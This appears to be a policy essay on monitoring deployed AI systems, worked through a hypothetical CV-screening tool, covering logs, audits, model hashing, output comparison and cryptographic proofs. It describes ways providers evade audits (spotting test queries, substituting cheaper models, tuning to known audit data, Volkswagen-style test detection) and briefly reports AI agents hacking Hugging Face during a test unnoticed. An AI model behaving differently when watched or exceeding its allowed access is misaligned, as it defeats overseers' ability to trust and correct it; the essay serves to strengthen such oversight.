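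Sharing responsibility can make accountability less clear. If the manufacturer, the hospital and the regulator are all responsible for a triage tool, each may assume that another is monitoring it. A shared scheme works only if it names one body to collect the figures and specifies who pays. Funding matters most for the hospital, which has to supply the data but benefits little when its figures reveal a fault that mainly affects patients elsewhere.

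The UK has one advantage over the US because the National Health Service (NHS) pays for most hospital care. It could refuse to buy an AI tool unless the manufacturer and the hospital both agreed to share data. Yesil reports that draft guidance would limit five prostate imaging tools to a two-year trial in the NHS instead of full adoption. A buyer can collect evidence this way without waiting for volunteers. But the NHS also hopes that AI will save its staff time, which may make it slow to conclude that a tool already in use doesn't work.

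### What a public monitor gains

A public monitor does not lose a client when it raises an alarm, so it avoids the strongest pressure on private monitors. It is still not fully independent. Companies' fees fund part of the FDA's work, and the agency may be reluctant to find fault with a device it let onto the market. Hiring ECRI puts some distance between the people who approved a device and those who evaluate it, but ECRI has a reason to please the FDA, which will decide whether to renew its contract. Publishing the dashboards should help, because outsiders could then see a bad result even if the agency preferred to ignore it.

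The other gain is that an authority can compare products. Suppose three companies sell CV screens and the rate of wrong rejections doubles for one company. An authority with figures for all three would suspect that company's latest update. If the rate doubled for all three in the same month, it would look for a change in the applicants, such as wide use of a new writing tool. A provider sees only its own product and could spend weeks searching its code for a fault that wasn't there. A private monitor with several clients could make the same comparison, but it would need their permission to use their data, whereas a law could let the authority use the data without permission.

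### Cost, skills, privacy and delay

Public monitoring needs a budget every year, even when nothing goes wrong. Martin (2018) reports in *FDA selects four firms to develop automated biological product reporting methods* that the FDA gave four companies contracts worth up to $75 million each to develop automated reporting of harm from drugs. The FDA may have spent far less than the $300 million maximum, but few authorities that supervise hiring software could afford even a tenth of that amount.

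Regulators are also short of expertise. The FDA is still developing ways to detect changes in the inputs and performance of AI devices, according to its *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring*. Coleman notes that Robert Califf, a former head of the agency, has said it cannot oversee AI after release on its own. Contractors can supply the missing skills, but a regulator still needs at least a few experts of its own to write the contract and recognise a poor analysis.

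Health records and job applications contain information that people did not expect a government to read. The 2018 contracts required only "indirect access" to patients' records. For example, analysts can send a query to each hospital, which runs it on its own computers and returns totals without names. A total of one or two patients can still identify somebody in a small town, so hospitals may withhold very small numbers, but this can hide a rare harm. If each of forty hospitals withheld two cases, the analysts would miss all eighty. A trusted intermediary could add up the small numbers before anyone else saw them.

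Government purchasing is slow. In July 2023 NESTcc (2023), a centre that works with the FDA on evidence about devices, invited bids for a "minimally viable" active surveillance system, a first version with only the essential features. It later chose the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton to help design and build the system. In March 2026 the FDA was still asking companies what real-time safety signals they could offer (FDA, *Real-Time Post-Market Signal For Enhanced Surveillance*, 2026). For AI devices, eighteen months will have passed between the FDA's request for comments and the end of ECRI's recruitment.

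An authority can avoid some of this delay by agreeing terms before it needs the work. The 2018 contracts left the quantity of work open, so the FDA could order individual tasks from the four companies for five years without a new competition each time. An authority for hiring software could sign a similar agreement with two or three research groups, then ask one to examine version 5 in the week that wrong rejections doubled.

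## What a monitor can see

A research group asked to examine version 5 would first have to decide what evidence to gather. It could test the CV screen with invented applications, read a sample of real ones or study the software's logs. It could also get usage totals from the provider, ask employers what happened to their applicants, and collect complaints.

| Source | What it reveals about the CV screen | What it misses | Who controls it | Cost in privacy and trade secrets |
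|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test queries from outside | Whether changing one detail of a CV changes the decision | How often the screen is wrong about real applicants | The monitor writes them, but the provider's system answers | No real applicants' data, though a rival could use many answers to copy the model |
| Sampled inputs and outputs | What real applicants sent and what the screen decided | Rare cases, and whether a decision was right until someone reviews it | The employer or the provider | High, because a CV describes a whole career |
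| System logs | The time and version of each decision, and any change a recruiter made | Whether the applicant was qualified | Whoever runs the software | Medium: entries lead back to individuals and may show how the product works |
| Usage totals | How many applications each version handled, and for which kinds of job | Every individual decision | The provider, or the company hosting its model | Low for applicants, but competitors could learn who the customers are |
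| Deployers' outcome data | Who got an interview or a job, and how they performed | How rejected applicants would have done | The employers | High for the staff concerned |
| Complaints | Harms nobody had thought to measure | People who don't know the screen wronged them | The applicants, then whoever receives the complaint | The applicant may have to give up her anonymity |

### Testing from outside

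A monitor can send a CV-screening system two CVs that differ in one detail, such as membership of a disability charity, and see whether the decision changes. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes earlier research in which language models changed their hiring decisions when only the applicant's name was different. The monitor can repeat this test after every update without using anyone's personal data.

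Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much a tester gains from seeing inside a system as well as its outputs. They trained 1,650 small models to make yes-or-no predictions about invented people in two groups. A second program estimated the gap between the groups' average predictions. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut its average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the program was reasonably large. Access to the models' internal calculations cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. The smaller gain makes sense because the gap is calculated from outputs, which the tester already has.

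Internal access mattered much more when the developer cheated. In a second experiment, the developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. A tester who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance at spotting the false ones, however many queries they sent. They did better once they could see the model's raw scores and internal layers. These models had only five inputs each, so the exact figures would not carry over to a commercial CV screen. But a provider would still find it easier to fake a decision than all the calculations behind it.

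A provider could treat test queries differently from ordinary traffic (*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, 2026), and changing a few answers may be enough to hide unfairness (*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, 2026). The monitor can make its tests harder to spot by sending its invented CVs through an ordinary employer's account.

### Why logs cannot show who was qualified

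A typical line in the screen's log might be "application 4417, version 5, score 38, cut-off 50, rejected". The line would be the same whether the applicant was an experienced bookkeeper with an oddly formatted CV or had no relevant experience.

Adding up the lines does not show whether a new version makes more mistakes. Suppose the fifty employers receive 20,000 applications a month, and versions 4 and 5 each reject 15,000. Version 5 could have rejected 200 more qualified people and 200 fewer unqualified ones, and the totals would be the same. Storing the whole CV beside each decision would help only if somebody who understood the job read it.

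Outcome data are an incomplete remedy because employers eventually learn whether the people they interviewed were any good, but learn nothing about the people they turned away. Researchers call this the "selective labels" problem. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024), which tested CV-screening algorithms on applications to a Fortune 500 company, used three partial remedies for it.

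The researchers first looked only at applicants the company had interviewed, and checked whether those with higher scores were more likely to be hired. For the CV screen, this would show whether the scores predicted hiring among people who passed, but not how many good applicants it had rejected. The researchers then estimated how the other applicants would have done from the results of similar people who got interviews. This works only if some similar people were interviewed. If version 5 rejected everyone with a two-year career gap, the monitor would have nobody to compare them with.

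The third remedy was possible because the company happened to assign applications at random to strict and lenient recruiters. Lenient recruiters let through some people whom strict ones would have rejected, so the company found out how those people did. An automated screen applies the same cut-off to everyone, but employers could get similar evidence by interviewing a random 1% of the people it rejects. That would be 150 interviews a month, or three per employer.

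Li and colleagues also tested an algorithm that deliberately picks some applicants for whom its predictions are uncertain, so that their results can improve later predictions. A standard algorithm would have cut the share of Black and Hispanic people among those interviewed from 9.4% to 4.2%, leaving the company with even less evidence about whether it was misjudging them. The exploring algorithm raised the share to 24.3%. The researchers estimated that the company would have hired 27% of the exploring algorithm's picks, 32% of the standard algorithm's and 10% of the human recruiters'.

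The results for human recruiters cast some doubt on the blind review that the CV example relies on. Among the people the company interviewed, how likely a recruiter was to select someone was almost unrelated to whether that person was eventually hired. The comparison is a little unfair to a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each application, because recruiters in ordinary screening are often in a hurry, and being hired also depends on accepting the offer. Still, a monitor should not treat the reviewers' judgments as the truth, and could use the random interviews to check them.

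A monitor also cannot tell from one employer's data whether the same people are rejected everywhere. If five employers each reject 80% of applicants independently, an average applicant has a 33% chance of being rejected by all five. If all five use the same screening tool and it gives the same result for her each time, the chance is 80%. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found that where employers relied on one vendor, more applicants were rejected everywhere than would be expected if the decisions were independent. To detect this, a monitor needs a code that identifies the same applicant at different employers, which makes the data considerably more sensitive.

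### Linking model use, application use and incidents

In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop want governments to combine three kinds of information that different companies usually hold. The first is model use, meaning which products run on a given AI model, how heavily they use it and in which industries, which the company hosting the model generally knows. The second is application use, meaning what people do with a product, and the product's developer has most of that information. The third is incidents and wider effects, which are known mainly from reports, surveys and observation.

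Suppose a nurse complains to an equality body that a hospital rejected her within a minute despite her twelve years' experience. Her complaint alone might describe a single mistake. Records from the provider of the hospital's CV-screening software then show that version 5 of the software rejected her, and that the hospital was using it for nursing jobs although its permitted use covers only office jobs. Five other employers were doing the same. Records from the company that hosts the software's language model show that the provider switched to a newer model on the day it released version 5, and that two competing CV screens use the same model.

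The authority can now tell six employers to stop screening nurses, and it knows to test the two competing products. It does not yet know whether the new model or the unpermitted use caused the rejection. The monitor could find out by running the nurse's application through version 4, which used the older model.

This only works if the records can be matched. The complaint has to identify the employer and the date, the provider's records have to include the version, and the host has to know which customer sent each request. Companies also have reasons to resist disclosure. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that usage figures by industry could show competitors gaps in the market, and that a duty to report misuse could encourage companies to detect less of it. Some AI developers publish anonymised usage statistics, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes disclosure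 overall as limited.

Usage monitoring can also become surveillance. In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) warn that government scanning of people's conversations with chatbots would limit political freedom. One option they mention is to restrict usage monitoring to businesses that deploy autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. This would probably still allow monitoring of hiring software, but not of private conversations.

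### The difficulties NIST collected

Rao and colleagues collected the problems practitioners have with monitoring for NIST's report AI 800-4, published in March 2026. They started with 23 papers and added others from citations and suggestions until they had 87. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops, attended by 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. The report gives the total attendance as more than 250, but these figures add up to 216. Nobody recorded the sessions, so two reviewers used notes to sort the participants' comments by type of monitoring and type of difficulty.

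As with the rejected applicant, practitioners often have no reliable set of correct answers against which to check a system in use, or they get one late and at high cost. Logs may also be scattered across several companies' machines. For the CV screen, the employer's recruitment software, the provider's server and the model's host could each hold some of them.

Some AI use leaves no trace in any official log. Workshop participants pointed out that staff may use AI services on personal accounts and devices. If a recruiter pasted CVs into her own chatbot, her employer's records would show her making decisions unaided. Participants also doubted that asking users for feedback would fill such gaps, since most people ignore pop-up surveys and those who answer tend to be unhappy. Companies also have little incentive to report incidents.

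The report is good evidence that these problems exist, but not of how common or serious each one is. The number of comments on a subject depended partly on who took part. Workshop participants talked relatively more about how people interact with AI, for example, while the papers covered security more.

### What companies can already supply

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models while they are running, and found that commercial products already existed for fifteen of them, including four of the six monitoring methods. Large model hosts can already measure how much text each request uses and how much of that text is the model's reasoning, record which region served the request, and trace the request to a customer's account.

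The host of the CV screen's model could therefore tell an authority how many requests the CV provider sent each day, but not necessarily which employer or applicant was behind each one. It may also keep detailed records only briefly. OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none. The CV provider would need to keep its own copies to meet the longer periods that EU law requires.

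Some models also write out their reasoning. If the CV-screening model wrote that it had rejected someone because of a career gap, the monitor would have a useful lead but not proof, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the calculations that produced its answer.

Ansari based the ratings on companies' documentation. A "deployable" rating means only that a product exists, whether or not a regulator could rely on it. The ratings also apply only if the company running the model cooperates. None of the twenty methods would be adequate against a government running a model on its own machines.

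Even complete access to data helps little if nobody notices what the data show. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, during a security test. OpenAI found out a week later because its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

### Why a complete log may not prove a breach

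An authority that wants to act on a log also has to show that the events in it broke the law. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, gives the example of two AI agents at one company. One is allowed to read confidential papers about a deal, and the other to message the company's traders. Passing information from the papers to the traders would be a breach. A log that lists a file opened at 10:00 and a message sent at 10:05 does not show whether the message drew on the file. Tamper protection would prove only that nobody had changed the list afterwards.

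Janssen argues that such a log must also put events into the categories the law uses, such as "confidential source" and "recipient who must not receive it", and record the relation that matters, in this case that the message was derived from the file.

The CV screen raises a similar question, because EU law requires that people be able to oversee and override a high-risk system. Suppose the log shows that version 5 rejected an applicant at 10:00, that the employer's system emailed her at 10:01 and that no recruiter intervened. A recruiter may have looked at the decision and agreed, or no recruiter may have had permission to change it or enough time to try. To settle this, the log would have to record who could override the decision and how long they had. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions that could help designers of such logs, including what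 data HR teams might supply on candidates' appeals and how a company shows that it has preserved evidence unaltered during an investigation.

Janssen's argument covers only yes-or-no questions about particular events. It leaves out discrimination, which a monitor usually has to establish by comparing many decisions and knowing which group each applicant belongs to. A log can also have every necessary field and still be false. The argument does not show how often real logs lack the necessary information. Janssen plans to test this by giving three panels of experts different versions of the same records, but has not reported results.

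### Systems on the deployer's own machines

A provider or host can supply information only if requests pass through its computers, and they don't when an employer runs the CV screen on its own server. The employer may keep excellent logs, but nobody else sees them, and the provider may not even know how many applications the system handles.

Open-weight models make it more common to run AI on privately owned machines, because their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download. Many users still run these models through a cloud company, which can count requests as it would for any other model. On a private machine, there is no cloud company to do this. Ansari concludes that such use has no shared monitoring and suggests controls over the chips as a fallback. Chip controls would reveal little about a CV-screening system, which might run on an ordinary office server. The developer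 also cannot take back a faulty model once people have downloaded it.

Open-weight models are easier to test because a monitor can download the same model an employer uses, examine its internal calculations and send it as many queries as it likes without asking the developer. The results apply to the employer's system only if the employer runs the model unchanged, and many employers will have retrained it or written their own instructions for it.

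Most of the evidence about systems of this kind has to come from the deployers. A provider that sells software for customers' own servers could require them to report monthly totals as a condition of the licence. A free download may come with no contract to enforce, so a law would have to put the duty on the employer directly. An employer that ignored that duty would be hard to find except through complaints, inspections or its own staff.

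### Protecting applicants and trade secrets

Sampling is the simplest way to protect applicants' privacy. If a monitor reads 2,000 of the 20,000 applications, the other 18,000 people keep their CVs private. Removing names may not be enough to protect the 2,000, since a list of jobs and dates can identify someone. Small samples also include too few people from small groups. If 0.5% of applicants have a particular disability, the monitor will see about ten of them a month, and by the next month the provider will have released another version. The monitor could draw extra cases from that group, but it would first need to know who has the disability, which is more sensitive than most of the information in a CV.

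A restricted-access room protects trade secrets better. The monitor's staff examine the system on the provider's premises and take away only their findings. After the Hugging Face breach, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues describe this as the only external investigation. The researchers could look into seven questions agreed in advance, but they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. An investigation limited to agreed questions can miss a more important one. For the CV screen, a law could let the monitor choose its own questions and run stored applications through versions 4 and 5 in the room. The provider could ask to keep its code out of the report, but not the error rates.

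Reporting only totals, as hospitals can do with patient records, would work for hiring too. In the UK, payment companies already send aggregated data to the national statistics office. The main drawback is that somebody has to choose the totals in advance. If employers reported wrong rejections without separating them by version, the monitor could not find out later whether version 5 had caused them.

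Small totals can identify people, as with the hospital records, and so can the difference between two totals. Suppose an employer reports on Monday that the screen has rejected three disabled applicants, and on Tuesday that it has rejected four. If only one person applied in between, anyone who knows who applied learns that she is disabled and that the screen rejected her. Monthly totals make this less likely. Employers could also blur their figures by adding or subtracting one at random, but across fifty employers this would typically shift the combined total by about seven, a large error for a monitor trying to tell 20 wrong rejections from 40. A trusted intermediary like the one suggested for hospitals could blur only the combined total, shifting it by only one.

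## Checking that the running system is the one assessed

In the CV example, the monitor grouped the wrong rejections by the version number in each log entry and traced the extra ones to version 5. But the provider's software writes that number. If the provider swapped the model and kept the number, or gave some employers a cheaper model under the same number, the monitor would be comparing the wrong groups. The monitor therefore needs a way to check which model is running. The law also has to define how much a system can change before it counts as a different one.

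### Which changes make a different system

The AI Act treats a high-risk system as a new one, which needs a new assessment, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the first assessment did not cover and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A provider whose first assessment covered monthly retraining could therefore keep retraining without a new certificate.

The Act is less clear about how certain anyone has to be that compliance has suffered. Ferrario quotes the definition, which covers changes that affect compliance, and an explanatory recital, which covers changes that may affect it, such as a new operating system. If the CV screen moved to a new operating system and every decision stayed the same, the definition would not apply. But the provider could only know this by testing, so the recital is the better guide to when to test.

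*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a retailer that buys a CV-screening system for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then uses the system to evaluate staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. If the first assessment did not anticipate these changes, they probably count as a substantial modification. The retailer may then take on the provider's legal duties, because it made the changes.

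Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies, retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications, or adjust the scoring weights and the cut-off on the vendor's settings page. The vendor might replace the system's language model with a newer one that significantly affects the system's accuracy. Schnurr does not settle these cases, and in June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on them.

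Schnurr also points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider that planned for "improvements to the model" could count almost any update as planned. Assessors should therefore accept a planned change only if the plan includes a test and a limit. The think tank CERRE published Schnurr's paper in a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. These companies might prefer a narrow definition of substantial modification, but the paper's examples show fairly where the law is unclear.

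A similar question arises when two copies of a system exist side by side. If a recruitment agency sold the CV screen under its own brand, an alarm about either product should lead the authority to check the other. Ferrario finds no rule in the Act for deciding whether two systems are the same. He proposes treating them as the same if they have the same function, the same requirements for working properly and the same measured performance against those requirements.

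That level would combine accuracy, fairness, safety and other measures into one score, so a small drop in one measure would not force a new assessment. This would be risky for hiring, because a version that was more accurate overall but rejected more disabled applicants could get the same score. Each measure should therefore keep its own limit.

### How quickly an audit can go out of date

New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the result can serve as evidence for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether an audit of a language model stays accurate that long. The models played an investor who read a start-up's pitch and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in their university and name, which suggested their gender and origin. Facchini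 asked models the same questions in September 2025, a year later, and again five weeks after that, making 248,400 requests.

Four models were tested in 2025. A year later, their providers had retired two of them and a hosting company had withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name. In 2025 it offered founders from elite universities about €17,000 more than other founders, and in 2026 about €13,000 more. By 2026 it no longer favoured French names over white American ones.

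Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured had changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005), but no single effect passed a stricter test that allowed for the small number of founder names. Results five weeks later were close to those of September 2026, which makes ordinary variation a less likely explanation. Facchini could not tell whether OpenAI had replaced the model or changed something around it, and the 2025 records did not include the model name the service reported.

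Replacing a model can also shift a bias to a decision that the old audit would not cover. In 2025 DeepSeek's model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and the elite founders it funded received about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who measured only the amounts would have reported an improvement. The old audit was still useful as a warning, because every model favoured elite founders in every run.

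Providers gave less notice of changes than a yearly audit would need. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice before retiring a model of this kind, although their policies called for six. In October 2026, Google redirected requests that named Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the change in a changelog, but the model's responses did not show it. None of the standard contracts that Facchini read guaranteed a stable model.

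Facchini recommends repeating an audit when the model changes instead of at fixed intervals, and making every response identify the version that produced it. Both would help, but users would still have to trust the provider to name the version accurately. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 favoured elite founders more strongly in October than in September, although its responses gave the same version name in both months. Facchini ran it only twice, so the difference may have been ordinary variation.

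### Three technical checks

Besides checking the model's name, a monitor can compare its files or answers with those of the assessed model, or ask for a mathematical proof of which model produced an answer.

| Check | What the assessor records | What the monitor checks later | Whom or what it must trust | What can still change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | A short code calculated from the model's file | The code for the file now running | The company that operates the computers | Instructions, tools and filters around the model |
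| Output comparison | Answers to secret test queries | New answers to the same queries | Everyone who knows the queries | Behaviour that the queries do not touch |
| Cryptographic proof | A code that commits the provider to one model | A proof attached to each answer | The proof method and the software that checks it | What happens before and after the model does its work |

### Comparing the files

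A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one digit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. An assessor can calculate a hash of a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) on the day it issues the certificate.

Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, proposed giving the hash to the company whose computers run the model. They wanted developers to release only models checked by a public trust, which would also license training data. The company would calculate the hash of the file it received. If this differed from the hash it had been given, it would refuse to run the model and alert the trust.

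The check takes few resources and does not reveal the weights to the monitor. But if the CV provider ran the model on its own servers, it would be checking itself, as would a cloud company running a model it had built. If the CV provider rents its language model from a company such as OpenAI, the provider never holds the weights, so the model's owner would have to cooperate.

Checking the weights also leaves much of the system unchecked. Facchini notes that Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 with a new safety filter but the same weights, so a hash of the weights would have shown no change. The CV provider could also tell the same model to reject people with career gaps. The assessor could detect such changes by hashing the instructions, tools, filters and settings as well. But correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions would produce as complete a mismatch as replacing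 the model, because a hash doesn't show how much has changed.

Updates to other companies' software can also affect a system. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one AI system rates patients' surgical risk and another uses that rating to decide when to raise an alarm after the operation. An update to the first can make the second less accurate, even though the second hasn't changed. Similarly, if an employer used other software to extract the text from each CV, an update could make that software skip the last page. The CV screen could then become less accurate even though all its hashes would still match.

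### Comparing the answers

A monitor that cannot see the weights can send the system test queries and compare its answers with the ones the assessor recorded. Suppose the assessor ran version 1 twice on the same 1,000 applications and got a different decision on 5 of them, because language models often choose their words partly at random. If 6 decisions differ from the recorded ones next month, the monitor has little reason for concern, but 40 would probably mean that something has changed. The change may not be bad, since all 40 could be corrected mistakes.

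Chan and colleagues suggest using unusual, secret queries and comparing the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next word. These probabilities can reveal differences that don't show in the finished answers. Some developers add noise to their models' outputs to stop competitors from copying the models, and they would have to tell the monitor how they do it.

An assessor without the weights can still record a system's answers and compare them with later ones. Chan and colleagues are therefore slightly too pessimistic in concluding that outsiders can do little if only the developer holds the final weights. But the assessor could not work out the right answers to new queries later, and the provider might learn to recognise the old queries. Recording several thousand answers at the start, and using each query only once, would delay the problem.

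Output comparison can also wrongly flag an honest provider that has changed a permitted setting. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in coding agents, which are AI services that write and edit software. Customers usually pay according to the model behind the service, so a provider can save money by secretly using a cheaper one. An honest provider might add instructions, switch off the model's step-by-step reasoning or use an official compressed version. In tests with one model, each of six earlier methods wrongly flagged honest services in at least one permitted configuration. Three rejected every service with reasoning switched off.

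Testing on more tasks made false accusations more common, because a larger sample makes harmless differences easier to detect. When Lu and colleagues compared services only with the default configuration, quadrupling the number of tasks raised the average false accusation rate from 24% to 37% for the models with downloadable weights.

CertClaim, their alternative, starts with a list of permitted configurations, six to nine for each model in the experiments. The auditor gives the genuine model coding tasks in every configuration and records how it works, including how many steps it takes and how it recovers from errors. It then gives similar tasks to the service under test. For each configuration *g*, a statistical test calculates *p*<sub>*g*</sub>, which is roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the service were honestly using *g*. The auditor rejects the service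 only if

max *p*<sub>*g*</sub> ≤ 0.05

The auditor rejects a service only if even the best-fitting configuration fits badly. An honest service is using one of the listed configurations, and the test for that configuration wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time. Adding other configurations cannot raise this rate, because the auditor must reject every configuration before rejecting the service. The same configuration must also explain all the evidence, so a cheap model cannot pass by resembling the genuine one with reasoning switched on in one test and with reasoning switched off in another.

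For Qwen3.5-27B, comparing services only with the default configuration wrongly flagged 68.6% of the honest ones, while using the full list wrongly flagged 1.4%. For the seven other models, using the full list wrongly flagged between 0% and 7.1%. The highest rate exceeds the 5% target, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. When Lu and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of honest services failed, CertClaim caught 97% of the substitutes on average. It was weakest at detecting models made by blending the genuine one with a close relative.

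Dishonest sellers can also try to recognise the tests. When a seller answered half of one set of test questions with the genuine model, CertClaim caught a compressed substitute only 15% of the time. A simple program that had seen ten earlier audits could recognise almost all the artificial coding tasks, but only about 1% of those drawn from real software projects. A monitor testing the CV screen should therefore prefer stored real applications to obviously invented ones.

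The method would need some changes before a regulator could rely on it. Lu and colleagues built their lists from public information such as developers' documentation, but a regulator's list should contain only configurations that the assessor has tested against the 1% limit, because a genuine model can still reject too many qualified people. For models without public weights, the comparison data come from the developer's own service. If the developer changes the model, new data will reflect the changed version, so the monitor should keep the answers from the day of assessment. The monitor would also need a stricter threshold for repeated tests, since monthly checks on fifty employers' systems would produce two or three false accusations a month at a 5% error rate.

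### Proving which model answered

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the computer operator. The provider publishes a commitment, a code calculated from the weights and a random number. The code reveals nothing about the weights, but the provider cannot later claim that it came from different ones. The assessor can sign the commitment when it issues the certificate.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) explains how a provider can then attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For the CV screen, the statement would be that the provider knows a model *M* that matches the published commitment and turns application *x* into decision *y*. The employer's software could check the proof without seeing *M*.

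In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) suggested combining cryptographic evidence with a trusted register of audited models. The CV screen's entry could list the commitment beside the version number, and an employer could use it to confirm that each decision came from the registered model.

The proof covers only the step from *x* to *y*. It does not show that *x* contained the whole CV, or that the employer's software acted on *y*. Proofs for large models take far more computing than the answers, so the provider might have to prove only a random sample. The provider would then have to send each decision before learning whether the monitor wanted a proof, because otherwise it could use the certified model for the sampled applications and a cheaper one for the rest.

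### Why the test data must be fresh

Providers can use the same kind of proof to show that a hidden model passed an audit. Luck and colleagues found that even a valid proof can be poor evidence of how the model will perform in use. If a provider knows the audit data in advance, it can prepare a model that does well on those data and badly on others of the same kind. In one experiment, a model prepared this way passed with over 99% accuracy but was right less than 30% of the time on new examples from the same source, even though the cryptography had worked and the provider had not switched models.

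Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and judged six of them at least partly vulnerable, though some papers gave too little detail for a firm verdict. The remedy is to make the provider commit to a model before the assessor chooses test data that had no influence on the model or its training. Once the provider has learned much about the data, the assessor cannot safely reuse them for the next version.

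The CV screen has a steady supply of new job applications. If the provider commits to version 6 on 1 June, applications that arrive later cannot have influenced it. The monitor could run version 6 on them for two weeks while version 5 kept making the real decisions. The fifty employers would review about 1,000 applications in that time. A version exactly at the 1% limit would wrongly reject about 10 of them.

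### The Volkswagen case

Even fresh data cannot expose a system that detects when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official laboratory tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emissions controls fully only during those tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. A hash check would not have revealed the difference, because the cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found it by driving cars with measuring equipment on board.

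The recruiters' blind reviews guard against a CV screen that treats test applications differently, because the reviews cover decisions about real applicants. Employers should choose which applications to review only after the screen has made its decisions, so that the software cannot detect which ones a recruiter will read. The monitor can also run some of those applications through a stored copy of the certified version. If the copy's decisions differ from the live system's more often than chance would explain, the live system may have changed or the software may behave differently in tests.

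### Which updates need a notice, a retest or a new certificate

The provider of the CV screen should notify the monitor of every update, and send the new hashes, before any employer receives the update. Notice is enough if the update cannot affect a decision or if it returns the screen to a version or configuration that has already passed. Other changes to the weights, instructions, filters or settings need a retest on fresh applications. A new use or a new kind of information about applicants needs a new certificate.

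| Update to the CV screen | What it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new layout for the recruiter's results page | Notice | The scores, their order and the decisions stay the same |
| A return from version 5 to version 4 | Notice, if version 4 passed its own test | The monitor already has results for it |
| A cut-off within the range that the assessor tested | Notice | The certificate covers it |
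| A cut-off outside that range, or new scoring weights | Retest | More qualified people could fall below the line |
| Monthly retraining on the same kind of applications | Retest | The weights change, but the use does not |
| New instructions or a new filter | Retest | Decisions can change while the weights stay the same |
| A newer language model inside the screen | Retest if the certificate planned for it, otherwise a new certificate | The old results may not apply to the new model |
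| Use on nurses or for promotions | New certificate | The assessor tested only applications for office jobs |
| Analysis of applicants' videos | New certificate | The screen would judge people on information that nobody has assessed |

To fit the AI Act, the first assessment should list the changes that need only a retest, with the test and limit for each. If an unplanned change affects compliance, the system would need a new assessment even if it passed a retest. An employer that wanted to use the screen on nurses would have to obtain the new certificate itself, unless the provider had already obtained one.

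The provider would propose a category for each update, and the monitor could insist on a stricter one. An urgent security repair could go out at once and be retested afterwards, with the previous version ready in case it failed. Ordinary updates would wait for two weeks of testing. In that time, version 5, with its error rate of 2.4%, would have wrongly rejected about 24 of the 1,000 reviewed applications before it had rejected any real applicants.

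## When the evidence justifies an alarm

Version 5 is expected to make 24 wrong rejections in a two-week test, which would be clear evidence against it. Thirteen would be much harder to interpret, because a system exactly at the 1% limit would produce 13 or more by chance about one time in five. Whoever sets the alarm threshold therefore has to decide how much evidence is enough.

A monitor can raise a false alarm about a system that meets the limit, or miss a breach and leave a faulty system in use. Even a correct alarm can come too late for the people the system has already turned away. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm at the end of each month if the 2,000 reviewed cases include at least 30 wrong rejections. In any one month, a system at the limit has about a 2% chance of causing an alarm, and a system with double the permitted error rate has about a 4% chance of going undetected. Raising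 the threshold to 35 wrong rejections lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 0.1% but increases the chance of missing the doubled error rate to 19%. Reducing both risks would take more reviews.

### Why repeated tests mislead

An ordinary statistical test calculates a p-value, the chance that a compliant system would do at least this badly. With the usual 5% cut-off, a compliant system fails one test in twenty. That may be acceptable for a single test, but a monitor keeps testing. Over twenty independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

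1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> = 64%

The monitor could instead test all the evidence collected so far at each look. Successive tests would share most of their data, and twenty evenly spaced looks would give about a 25% chance of a false alarm. The chance keeps rising with every further look. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who checks a p-value indefinitely is certain to reject a compliant system eventually.

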